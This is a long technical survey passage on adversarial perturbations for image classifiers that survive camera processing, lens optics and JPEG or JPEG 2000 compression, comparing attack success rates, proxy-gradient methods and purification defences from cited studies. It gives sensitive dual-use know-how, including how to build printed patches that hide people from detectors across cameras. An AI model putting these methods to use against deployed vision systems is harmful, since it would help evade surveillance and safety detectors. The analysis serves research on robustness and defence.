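Manufacturers combine these operations differently. Intel's Movidius Myriad 2 removes noise before demosaicing and again afterwards, with separate filters for brightness and colour. It also sharpens the image, and one of its tone-mapping stages is local, so its curve depends on the surrounding pixels. The ARM Mali-C71 can merge several exposures and maps tones both before and after demosaicing, and the diagram of its stages shows no separate sharpening. It is impractical to work out by hand how either sequence transforms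 a given change to the raw image, so Phan and colleagues measured it.

### Four ISPs behind one camera

Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor and captured them as raw data with a camera on a tripod. They ran the captures through the Myriad 2, the Mali-C71 and two simple software ISPs. Both software ISPs balanced the colours and demosaiced, and one also applied the bilateral filter. The researchers then shrank the output to 224 by 224 pixels and fed it to ResNet-101, a standard classifier they had fine-tuned on ISP output so that unfamiliar colours alone would not cause errors.

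In the ISP experiments, the researchers added the perturbation to the raw capture, not to the image on the monitor. They limited it to 2,000 on a scale of 65,536 levels. That is about 3% of the range, close to 8/255, but this comparison understates the change in dark pixels. In a pixel at 5% of full scale, a change of 2,000 is about 60% of the pixel's value, and the tone curve above would turn it into 16 to 23 steps in the finished picture.

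To get gradients through the hardware, Phan and colleagues used neural-network proxies, a technique that Ethan Tseng and others had published in 2019 for tuning an ISP's settings. They trained each proxy on 4,200 captures to reproduce the ISP's output, then computed the perturbation using gradients through the proxy and the classifier together.

The proxies' output looked right, yet attacks computed through them often failed on the real hardware. The reason is that training rewarded a proxy for matching the ISP's output on ordinary pictures, which says little about how that output changes when the input does. As a toy example, let the true step be $h(x) = x$ and the proxy

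$$\tilde h(x) = x + 0.5\sin(4x).$$

The proxy's error is never more than half a step, which is too small to see. But its slope, $1 + 2\cos(4x)$, swings between −1 and 3, so in places the gradient has the wrong sign. An attack also favours changes that the proxy responds to strongly, including those that the real image signal processor (ISP) does not respond to. In one example, the attacker wanted a picture of a snowbird to be labelled "Shetland". The classifier gave that label with over 80% confidence when the proxy processed the picture, but still labelled it "snowbird" when the real ISP did.

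Phan and colleagues fixed this by retraining each proxy on images close to those under attack. They computed perturbations through the first proxy, ran the perturbed raw images through the real ISP and trained the proxy further on the outputs. The attack then also worked on the real hardware, where the classifier labelled the snowbird a Shetland with 89% confidence. Across the two hardware ISPs, retraining raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation bound they tried.

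Estimating the gradient by querying the real ISP would have avoided the proxy, but it would have taken hours per image, at a few thousand queries of three seconds each. Using the proxy is much faster, but the attacker must still be able to run the target's ISP on pictures of their choice. That is realistic for a chip on open sale. However, an ISP's output also depends on its settings, and buying the same chip does not automatically give an attacker the settings that a particular camera maker chose.

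### What transferred and what did not

Each row of the table is an attack computed for one ISP, and the columns show the results of running the same perturbed raw image through each of the four ISPs. For the intended ISP, Phan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced a specific wrong label, chosen at random in advance, but for the other three they counted any wrong label.

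| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Demosaicing and bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Demosaicing and bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

An attack that almost always worked on one camera usually failed on another. The real gap between the intended camera and the rest is wider than it looks, because the looser criterion applies to the other ISPs.

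The two software ISPs are the most informative pair because they differ only in a bilateral filter. The attack computed without the filter succeeded 98.2% of the time when the filter was absent and 40.4% when it was added. The attack computed with the filter still succeeded 94.3% of the time without it. Presumably a pattern computed without smoothing relies partly on detail that the filter removes, while a pattern that withstands smoothing doesn't depend on it to work. If that holds more widely, a tester who leaves a smoothing step out of the simulated chain will underestimate an attacker who includes it.

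To spare the other cameras, Phan and colleagues added a penalty to the attack. With $f$ for the intended camera and classifier together, $f_i$ for each of the others, $t$ for the chosen wrong label and $L$ for the usual measure of classification error, the attack minimises

$$L\big(f(x+d),\,t\big) + \sum_i L\big(f_i(x+d),\,f_i(x)\big).$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label on images from the intended camera, and the sum penalises any change in its output on images from the other cameras.

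With this restriction, attacks still succeeded on the intended ISP 92.2% to 98.2% of the time, at most 1.3 points less than before. Transfer to other ISPs fell below 5% in every case, and to 0.0% for the software ISPs. Under a stricter standard, which also requires that the classifier's confidence change by no more than 0.15 behind every other ISP, the attacks succeeded on 88% to 92% of images. The perturbations in the four finished pictures had a similar broad structure, but the classifier made the intended mistake on only one of the pictures.

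A perturbed raw file can therefore cause no error in a bench test but cause one in the field if the two use different ISPs, even with the same classifier. However, few adversaries can alter the data between a sensor and its ISP, because in most cameras the raw readings never leave the device. Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, also assume this access. They craft raw data that passes through an ISP and becomes an entirely different picture when software scales it to a particular size.

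### Through the lens

A second experiment was closer to a realistic attack because the perturbation was displayed on the monitor and had to pass through the lens, sensor and ISP. Phan and colleagues compared a commercial glass lens with a three-element plastic lens that they had designed and made, using the same sensor and Mali-C71 ISP for both. The proxy now modelled the whole process from the displayed image to the finished picture. They raised the perturbation bound to 20/255 because capture weakens the perturbation.

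Attacks built to work through only one of the lenses produced the chosen label 90.7% of the time for one lens and 91.5% for the other, and they transferred to the other lens about 5% of the time. Without that restriction, attacks transferred 41.4% of the time in one direction and 34.3% in the other. The perturbations for the two lenses had visibly different textures. Every lens passes coarse patterns at nearly full contrast and loses contrast as patterns get finer, at a rate that varies by lens. Phan and colleagues think the attack concentrates on the levels of detail that the lens it was built for passes well.

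In the supplement, Phan and colleagues also tested perturbations made without modelling the camera. With the plastic lens and the same optimisation method and bound, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, against up to 95% when they modelled the camera. Blind guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would succeed about 0.1% of the time too. Only the target label counted as a success, so the chain-unaware perturbations may still have caused other errors. In Kurakin and colleagues' photographs, where any wrong label counted, many chain-unaware perturbations survived. Phan and colleagues' camera-aware perturbations were also more structured and easier to see than their chain-unaware ones.

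The camera stood on a tripod with its axis aligned to the centre of the screen, so the proxy only had to learn one fixed view. The results therefore don't show how the attack performs at other distances or angles. An attacker targeting a particular lens from a moving viewpoint would need a single pattern that worked for both the lens and the changing view.

Phan and colleagues also attacked a hardened classifier, which Cihang Xie and others had trained on perturbed images and fitted with internal denoising. Xie's paper reports a 26.6% success rate for attacks on it. Through the camera, with a bound of 16/255 on the displayed image, the rate was as high as 58.2%. Phan and colleagues say this does not discredit the defence, because the ISP amplified the perturbation beyond 16/255 before it reached the classifier. The two figures come from different papers and image chains, so the size of the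 gap means little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for any robustness claim because a classifier hardened against changes of up to 16 steps at its input is not guaranteed to withstand a 16-step change in the scene.

### One patch for six cameras

Few attackers outside a laboratory know which camera will record them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a printed patch that would hide a person from the detector YOLOv5 on any camera. (This is a different Wei from the one whose team measured read noise.) Like Phan and colleagues, they trained a proxy, but theirs imitated a freely available ISP simulator and took six of its denoising, colour and tone settings as extra inputs. They alternated between changing the patch to make it more effective and changing the ISP settings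 to make it less effective.

They also tested two simplified versions, one with no ISP model and one with ISP settings drawn at random. A volunteer carried each patch in front of two cameras and four phones, which took 20 pictures each. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector missed the person and includes an older patch, AdvPatch, for comparison.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
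|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| No ISP model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| ISP with random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| ISP with settings chosen to weaken the patch | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Randomising the settings, which is expectation over transformation applied to the camera, did not help here. The average was 68.3%, compared with 70.0% with no ISP model. Designing the patch for the least favourable settings raised the average to 95.8%. One picture changes a cell by 5 points, so differences between individual phones mean little, but a gain of 26 points over no ISP model, across 120 pictures, is too large to be chance variation in the photographs. Some of the gain could still be due to chance in how the patch was computed, since each row depends on one patch.

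Wei and colleagues' digital tests conflict with their description of the ISP as a natural defender that weakens attacks, an idea they share with *All You Need is RAW*, whose defence reconstructs raw data and processes it again. They ran seven earlier patches through four altered ISP settings, and in 27 of the 28 combinations the detector missed more people than it had with the original images. With AdvPatch, for example, the miss rate rose from 19.7% to as much as 38.3%. Some of that increase is ordinary damage to the picture, because the rate for a patch of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%. Even so, the results give little sign that an ISP reliably protects the detector, and they fit better with Phan and colleagues' description, in which an ISP may destroy, introduce or amplify a pattern.

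More recent work considers the camera's effect on attacks but hasn't established how large it is. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that printed patches performed erratically and names lighting and losses during imaging as possible causes. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks that now simulate an ISP. It also lists an attack that poisons the training data of a neural-network ISP, planting a backdoor that makes the camera erase chosen objects from its pictures.

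### Noise before and after demosaicing

In a simulation of photographing a screen, whether a perturbation was added before or after demosaicing also affected how well it survived later steps. The chessboard pattern above produced an even tint because it matched the sensor's grid exactly. When a pattern doesn't quite match the grid, as with the coloured dots on a screen, the tint varies across the picture in coloured waves known as moiré.

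Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, simulated the whole process, from the screen's dots through the Bayer filters to demosaicing and denoising. Between the filters and demosaicing, they replaced sensor noise with noise of up to 4 steps, computed to fool Inception v3. For comparison, they kept the simulated moiré but added noise with the same limit after demosaicing instead. They then compressed the pictures as JPEGs at two quality settings, where a lower number means more lost detail. An attack counted as successful if Inception gave any wrong label.

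| Attack | Uncompressed | JPEG quality 40 | JPEG quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moiré, noise before demosaicing | 100% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Moiré, noise after demosaicing | 99.8% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Basic iterative attack, no moiré | 98.9% | 43.1% | 28.6% |

Noise inserted before demosaicing survived compression better, by 4.7 points at the milder setting and 8.1 at the harsher one. This is probably because demosaicing and denoising had already spread the noise over neighbouring pixels and smoothed away its finest detail, so JPEG had less to remove. The attack also took those steps into account when computing the noise, so the noise was designed to survive them.

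The bottom row shows that most of the resistance to JPEG came from the moiré simulation itself, which darkens, rotates and distorts the picture. The bound of 4 steps does not limit any of those changes. Niu and colleagues give no success rate for simulated moiré without the computed noise, so some of the errors in the first two rows might have occurred without the attack. The perturbed images also fooled five other classifiers 93% to 98% of the time, against 17% to 23% for the basic iterative attack, as one would expect if the distortion caused many of the errors. Nobody can control the noise in a real sensor, as Niu and colleagues partly concede when they call it "uncontrollable in a sense".

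## JPEG and JPEG 2000 compression

Adversarial perturbations often have to pass through JPEG, which Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos call an integral part of almost every web application. JPEG's designers wanted to discard detail that people would hardly miss, and many perturbations consist largely of such detail. The JPEG settings in Niu and colleagues' moiré test removed most of the effect of an ordinary iterative attack.

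### What JPEG does to a block of pixels

Shin and Song describe the steps of JPEG compression in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*. The encoder first converts each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is the weighted sum 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A perturbation that adds 8 to all three channels adds 8 to the brightness and leaves the colour values unchanged. One that adds 8 to red and subtracts 8 from green changes the brightness by only 2.3 but changes one of the colour values by 7.3. JPEG compresses colour more heavily than brightness.

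The encoder then averages each colour value over squares of two by two pixels. This reduces the 12 numbers for every four pixels to six: four brightness values and one average for each of the two colour channels. The null space therefore has half as many dimensions as the original image before any rounding.

Next, the encoder splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform converts the 64 values into 64 coefficients, which are the strengths of wave patterns that range from a flat block to one that changes sign at every pixel. It loses no information and preserves Euclidean length, so a perturbation is as large in the coefficients as it was in the pixels.

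The rounding comes last. The encoder divides each coefficient $C$ by a step $Q$ from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies by $Q$ again:

$$\hat C = Q \cdot \text{round}(C/Q).$$

At quality 50, the usual brightness table has a step of 11 for one of the coarsest patterns and 99 for the finest. In the colour table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. A quality setting of $q$ multiplies every step by $50/q$ when $q$ is below 50 and by $2 - q/50$ otherwise, so quality 25 doubles the steps and quality 75 halves them. Programs don't have to use these tables or this scaling. The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) gives the tables "as examples only", so quality 75 can give different steps in different programs.

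Suppose a perturbation changes the brightness of one block by 4 grey levels root-mean-square, all of it in a single wave pattern whose coefficient was zero in the original picture. The coefficient changes by $4 \times \sqrt{64} = 32$. No pixel changes by as much as 8, so the perturbation would satisfy a bound of 8/255. At quality 50, the finest pattern has a step of 99, so the coefficient rounds to zero (32/99 is 0.32) and the perturbation disappears. In the coarse pattern, which has a step of 11, the perturbation survives because 32/11 is 2.9, which rounds to 3, and the decoder restores the coefficient as 33.

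The same change of 32 fares differently at other qualities. The steps here are whole numbers, as encoders normally use.

| Quality | Step, finest pattern | 32 becomes | Step, coarse pattern | 32 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 32 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| 50 | 99 | 0 | 11 | 33 |
| 25 | 198 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

The fine pattern disappears abruptly as JPEG quality falls. At quality 68, its quantization step is 63, and rounding nearly doubles the perturbation, from 32 to 63. At quality 67, the step is 65, and rounding removes the perturbation completely.

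The assumption that the coefficient started at zero matters a lot. If the original coefficient is 40 and the step is 99, the clean value rounds to 0 but the perturbed value, 72, rounds to 99, so a change of 32 becomes a change of 99. If original coefficients were spread evenly across the step, these jumps would offset the erased changes on average. JPEG removes fine perturbations because fine-pattern coefficients in ordinary photographs tend to be close to zero. It should therefore remove less of a perturbation over heavily textured ground than over a calm lake or a bare field.

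### Early evidence that JPEG helps

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) kept the JPEG quality at 75 and varied the size of the perturbation. They used the fast method to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier that labelled 58% of the clean images correctly. The last column of the table shows the share of the lost accuracy that compression restored.

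| Change to every pixel value | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 steps | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 steps | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as much as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each perturbed image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back. This lowered accuracy on images with one-step perturbations from 23% to 7%, whereas JPEG compression had raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes.

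They hypothesized that, because nearly all the pictures used to train classifiers have been through JPEG, a perturbation may move a picture away from anything JPEG could have produced, and compressing it again may bring it back. But they wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations.

Rounding accounts for at least part of the dependence on perturbation size. If a perturbation of one intensity level is spread evenly over the 64 brightness patterns, each coefficient changes by about 1. At quality 75, that is less than half a rounding step for every pattern, so a coefficient that started at zero returns to zero. A change of 5 exceeds half a rounding step for about 14 of the patterns, and a change of 10 does so for about 23, mostly coarse ones. This is a rough estimate, since real perturbations are not spread evenly and coefficients are seldom exactly zero.

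Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the JPEG quality. They trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories) and on German traffic signs scaled to 48 by 48, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Stronger compression removed more of the attack up to a point, after which its own damage to the picture began to cause errors. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the steepest improvement came from saving at quality 100, where there is almost no rounding. Das and colleagues suspected that this came from the averaging of colour values, which their encoder performed at every quality. It may also matter that DeepFool stops as soon as it has caused an error, so a slight disturbance can restore the correct classification.

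They then retrained each classifier nine times, each time on images compressed at a different JPEG quality from 100 to 20. The nine retrained models each voted on the input image compressed at all nine qualities, giving 81 votes.

| Pictures | Attack | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, 81 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | fast method | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
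| Traffic signs | none | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | fast method | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

These are large gains with no loss on clean pictures, but the perturbations were computed without accounting for the compression. Das and colleagues considered an adversary who obtained the retrained models and attacked one of them, and found that the other models mostly compensated. They did not consider an adversary who accounted for the compression when computing the perturbation. They wrote that if an adversary learned the scheme, the defender could switch to a different combination of compression qualities.

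Some chain-unaware attacks survived JPEG compression. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) trained a neural network to produce perturbations that hide faces from a detector. Compression at quality 75 raised the share of faces detected from 0.5% to only 5%, although very low quality settings restored most detections. In *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018), almost all untargeted attacks still worked at quality 80, and about half did at quality 20. Results vary too much between chain-unaware attacks for any one of them to serve as a general destruction rate for JPEG.

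### Computing the perturbation through JPEG

In 2017 Shin and Song replied to the work on JPEG as a defence, citing both Dziugaite and colleagues and Das and colleagues. All the steps before rounding are linear, apart from a constant offset, so a program can compute gradients through them easily. For the rounding they used a differentiable proxy:

$$\text{round}(x) + \big(x - \text{round}(x)\big)^3.$$

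The approximation differs from true rounding by at most one eighth. Its slope is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, where a small change is most likely to alter the rounded value. The slope is almost zero for fine-pattern coefficients close to zero, so the attack tends to put little of its perturbation there.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the classifier ResNet-50. The attacks used the JPEG approximation, but the test compressed the images with a real JPEG encoder. The table covers attacks with a bound of 7/255, which count as successful only if ResNet-50 gives one particular wrong label. Each column shows the compression applied before classification.

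| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack computed for quality 25 worked well at quality 25 and very little elsewhere. The last row is an ensemble, which combines the gradients from all four versions of the system and gives more weight to the versions that the image currently fools least. If $L_i$ is the error that the attacker wants to increase on version $i$, the combined gradient for an attack that accepts any wrong label is

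$$\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}\right)\nabla L_i.$$

The "up to 691×" greater success than the baseline claimed in the paper's abstract is 69.1% divided by 0.1%, both at quality 25. The baseline, an attack that does not account for the processing chain, succeeded on one picture in 1,000, no better than blind guessing. One more success would have halved the ratio. At quality 75, the same two attacks differ by a factor of nine. With a bound of 9/255, the ratio at quality 25 is about 276 (82.9% divided by 0.3%). The paper's text gives 89.2% instead of 82.9%, apparently with two digits swapped.

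The improvement looks smaller again when any wrong label counts as a success. At quality 25, ResNet-50 labelled 60.2% of clean pictures correctly. A chain-unaware iterative attack with a bound of 3/255 lowered that to 44.2%, and the ensemble attack lowered it to 10.6%. The ensemble therefore removed about three times as much accuracy, which is far less than 691 times but still shows a serious weakness in the defence.

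Shin and Song tested the ensemble only at the three qualities it included. It might fail at qualities in between, as happened between Athalye and Sutskever's five fixed zooms, but the published results don't show whether it does. The obvious remedy is to draw a new random quality at each step, as in expectation over transformation.

*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier approximations and introduces one whose output is closer to a real encoder's. Closeness is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean a closer match. The new version improves on the best earlier one by 3.47 decibels on average, leaving less than half the mean squared error, and by 9.51 decibels at strong compression, leaving about a ninth. Reich and colleagues also report strong attacks using their approximation, which matters because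 Phan and colleagues' camera proxies showed that a close output match does not guarantee useful gradients.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses a simpler method, the straight-through estimator, which applies real rounding when computing the picture but ignores it when computing the gradient. People add the perturbation to their own photographs to stop others from making deepfakes by training DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a particular face, on them. According to the paper, the JPEG layer gives the optimiser information about which frequencies survive, so the perturbation moves into the low and middle ones. The estimator's gradient can't supply that information by itself, because it treats rounding the same way whether JPEG erases a coefficient or keeps it. Any such information must come from measuring the error on pictures that have actually been rounded.

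In 2025, *Human Aligned Compression* reported that JPEG is a viable defence only if the attacker does not account for it when designing the attack. According to *Keep It Real*, neural codecs, which replace JPEG's fixed formulas with trained networks, may be harder to attack when their output looks realistic.

### The price of guessing the quality wrong

An attacker who uploads a picture to a website may know that the site uses JPEG but not which quality setting. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) measured how much this hinders the attack. They started with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which searches for the least visible change that still causes the intended error, and added JPEG in two stages.

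| Attack | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG not modelled | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.0665 |
| One quality modelled | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.0684 |
| Quality found by search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.1210 |

The single JPEG quality that the attack assumed was presumably 80, where success is highest. Most of the benefit disappeared ten points away in either direction, and at quality 90 the attack did worse than one that ignored JPEG altogether.

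The full method queries the target system once for each picture and then searches for the quality setting that best suits the attack. This makes it about as successful at all three qualities as the fixed setting was at 80, but with nearly twice the distortion. The distortion figures are conditional averages, apparently over successful attacks only. If so, the larger figure is partly due to pictures on which the weaker attacks failed. Soares de Souza and colleagues chose a search because ensembles like those Shin and Song used make this sort of attack slow, but they have not yet compared the running times.

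An attack built for mild compression fails under harsher compression because harsher compression erases more patterns. An attack built for harsh compression can also fail under milder compression, because it can exploit the way rounding enlarges a change. At quality 25, one of the coarse patterns has a rounding step of 22, so a change of 12, just over half a step, rounds up to 22. At quality 75 the step is 6 and the change stays at 12, little more than half the strength the attacker was counting on. In *Clipping free attacks*, perturbations computed through an approximate JPEG stopped working altogether when there was no JPEG compression before the classifier.

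An untargeted perturbation made for one JPEG quality can still work at a higher quality. In Shin and Song's experiments, an attack computed for quality 50 with a bound of 3/255 left ResNet-50 only 6.5% accurate at quality 75, compared with 9.5% for the chain-unaware attack. It failed at quality 25, where accuracy was 45.9%. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) says that a perturbation made for quality 50 will fail at quality 75, which is too strong as a general rule. Compression milder than the attack was made for does far more harm to targeted attacks, as in the table for the 7/255 attacks.

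Some attackers avoid having to guess the JPEG quality by keeping away from fine patterns, which JPEG degrades heavily at almost any quality. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) smooths the perturbation so that it has less high-frequency content to lose, and needs no information about the quality. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation* also concentrates on the low and middle frequencies. A master's thesis from Hamburg, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, changed the coefficients directly and compared frequency ranges by how well the attacks succeeded for a given visible difference. Medium frequencies were often the best, most clearly when the image was JPEG-compressed before classification. This makes sense if compression removes the finest patterns and the coarsest are easier to see.

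The defender can also vary the amount of compression across a picture. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this according to the picture's content, and any ordinary JPEG decoder can open the resulting files. On 300 perturbed ImageNet pictures, this gave 82% accuracy, compared with 52% for ordinary JPEG at its best setting. An attack that assumes one quality for the whole picture would presumably be less effective, though an attacker who knew the method could model the variation as well.

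### JPEG 2000

Military and satellite imagery often uses JPEG 2000, which replaces JPEG's cosine patterns with wavelets. The simplest wavelet turns two neighbouring pixel values into their average and their difference, so 100 and 108 become 104 and 8. Applying this along the rows and columns gives a half-size picture and bands of fine detail, and repeating it on the half-size picture gives coarser bands. JPEG 2000 uses longer, overlapping filters and has no grid of 8-pixel blocks. The encoder orders its data so that it can cut the file off at a chosen size or quality, which discards the least important digits of the coefficients. How coarsely it rounds one part of the picture can therefore depend on what the rest contains, whereas JPEG's quality number fixes every rounding step in advance.

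Several official documents describe where JPEG 2000 is used. NITF, the US military's file format for imagery, and its NATO counterpart NSIF are containers that can hold images compressed in different ways. *History of NITFS*, by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says that NITF version 2.1 supports JPEG 2000 through a special profile. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* links the current profile to the NATO standard STANAG 4545 and the American MIL-STD-2500C. The test plan of JITC, the US military's interoperability testers, covers two more NATO standards, STANAG 4609 and 7023. For maps and other geographic data, DGIWG, a working group of defence mapping organisations, describes JPEG 2000 as best suited to images such as satellite and aerial photographs. OGC, a civilian standards body, publishes DGIWG's rules as a best practice.

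NITF files can also use ordinary JPEG. The GlobalSpec catalogue entry for another US military standard lists 8-bit greyscale, 24-bit colour and 12-bit greyscale JPEG for NITF. A tester therefore can't identify the codec from the NITF format alone. These documents also don't give the compression levels that operators use in practice. USGS's farmland photographs are a rare case where that figure is public.

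In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compared the two codecs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and Inception v3. They perturbed the pictures using the fast method with bounds of 5, 10 and 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the basic iterative method with a bound of 15. For a fair comparison, they compressed each perturbed picture with both codecs to the same PSNR, at four levels from 31 decibels down to 23. Compression changes pixel values by about 7 root-mean-square at 31 decibels and about 18 at 23.

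Accuracy was higher with JPEG 2000 in nine of the 16 combinations of attack and PSNR, higher with JPEG in six, and tied in one. Many of the gaps were only a point or two. JPEG 2000 is more effective according to the paper's abstract, but JPEG outperforms it at equal PSNR according to the discussion. The results don't clearly support either claim.

They also compressed the pictures as far as their software allowed. Here JPEG 2000 was better against every attack.

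| | Fast, 20 steps | Fast, 10 steps | Fast, 5 steps | Iterative, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 26.6% | 24.4% | 22.1% | 1.6% |
| JPEG, maximum | 37.8% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 22.9% |
| JPEG 2000, maximum | 42.8% | 52.3% | 63.4% | 51.1% |

At maximum compression, the JPEG 2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files between 9 and 11.5, so the wavelet codec, JPEG 2000, had discarded considerably more data. It still left a recognisable picture, which is an advantage, but the table doesn't show that wavelets remove perturbations better at the same file size. Aydemir and colleagues also report no control on compressed clean pictures.

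If the pictures had Inception's usual size of 299 by 299 pixels, a 5-kilobyte file has a compression ratio of more than 50:1, higher than the 40:1 of USDA's county files and the 10:1 of USGS's files. The mildest JPEG 2000 setting in the study, at 31 decibels, raised accuracy under the iterative attack only from 1.6% to 4.5%. The light compression that analysts prefer may therefore do little even against an attacker who doesn't account for it.

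All these attacks were chain-unaware. Nobody seems to have published an attack computed through JPEG 2000, and Soares de Souza and colleagues list it as future work. The wavelet transform is linear and has a usable gradient, so the obstacles are rounding and truncation of the data. Attackers soon got around rounding in JPEG. Truncation depends on the whole picture, including the perturbation, which might make a proxy harder to build, but no experiment has yet measured how much harder.

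## Learned compression and denoising placed before the model

JPEG weakens perturbations as a side effect of making files smaller. Some defenders add a processing step solely to remove perturbations. This is practical because the step can go in front of a model that is already in use.

### Five transformations from 2017

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five steps of this kind on ImageNet pictures. Three were simple: averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, each enlarged to 224 by 224; reducing pixel values to 3 bits, or eight levels; and applying JPEG compression at quality 75.

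The remaining two rebuild the picture. Total-variation smoothing drops about half the pixels at random and looks for the simplest picture $z$ that fits the ones it kept:

$$\min_z\ \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, TV(z).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one, and $TV(z)$ is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so no pixel in the result comes from the attacker's image.

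An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always worked on ResNet-50, which labels 76% of clean pictures correctly. With the random crops, it labelled 40% to 60% of the perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 30% to 40% for smoothing or quilting. Guo and colleagues then retrained the classifier on transformed pictures. With quilting, the retrained classifier withstood 80% to 90% of the perturbations computed on the original classifier.

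In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained weights but still did not know about the transformation. The perturbations had 6% of the picture's Euclidean length, or about 8 steps per pixel value at ordinary brightness. The last column of the table shows results for a classifier that other researchers had trained on perturbed images (adversarial training).

| Accuracy under attack | Random crops | Smoothing | Quilting | Adversarial training |
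|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast method | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative method | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker knew all of the adversarially trained system but only part of each system that used a transformation. The attacks on the transformation systems were all chain-unaware, as defined above.

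Guo and colleagues considered attackers who know the defence. They wrote that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, and they expected a median filter to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They also criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But they left attacks designed for their own transformations to future work.

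### The 2018 reply

Within a few months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted that year, including Guo's. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

Write $g$ for the added step and $f$ for the classifier. A purifying step should leave a picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the slope of $g$ should on average be close to 1. The attacker can therefore use

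$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

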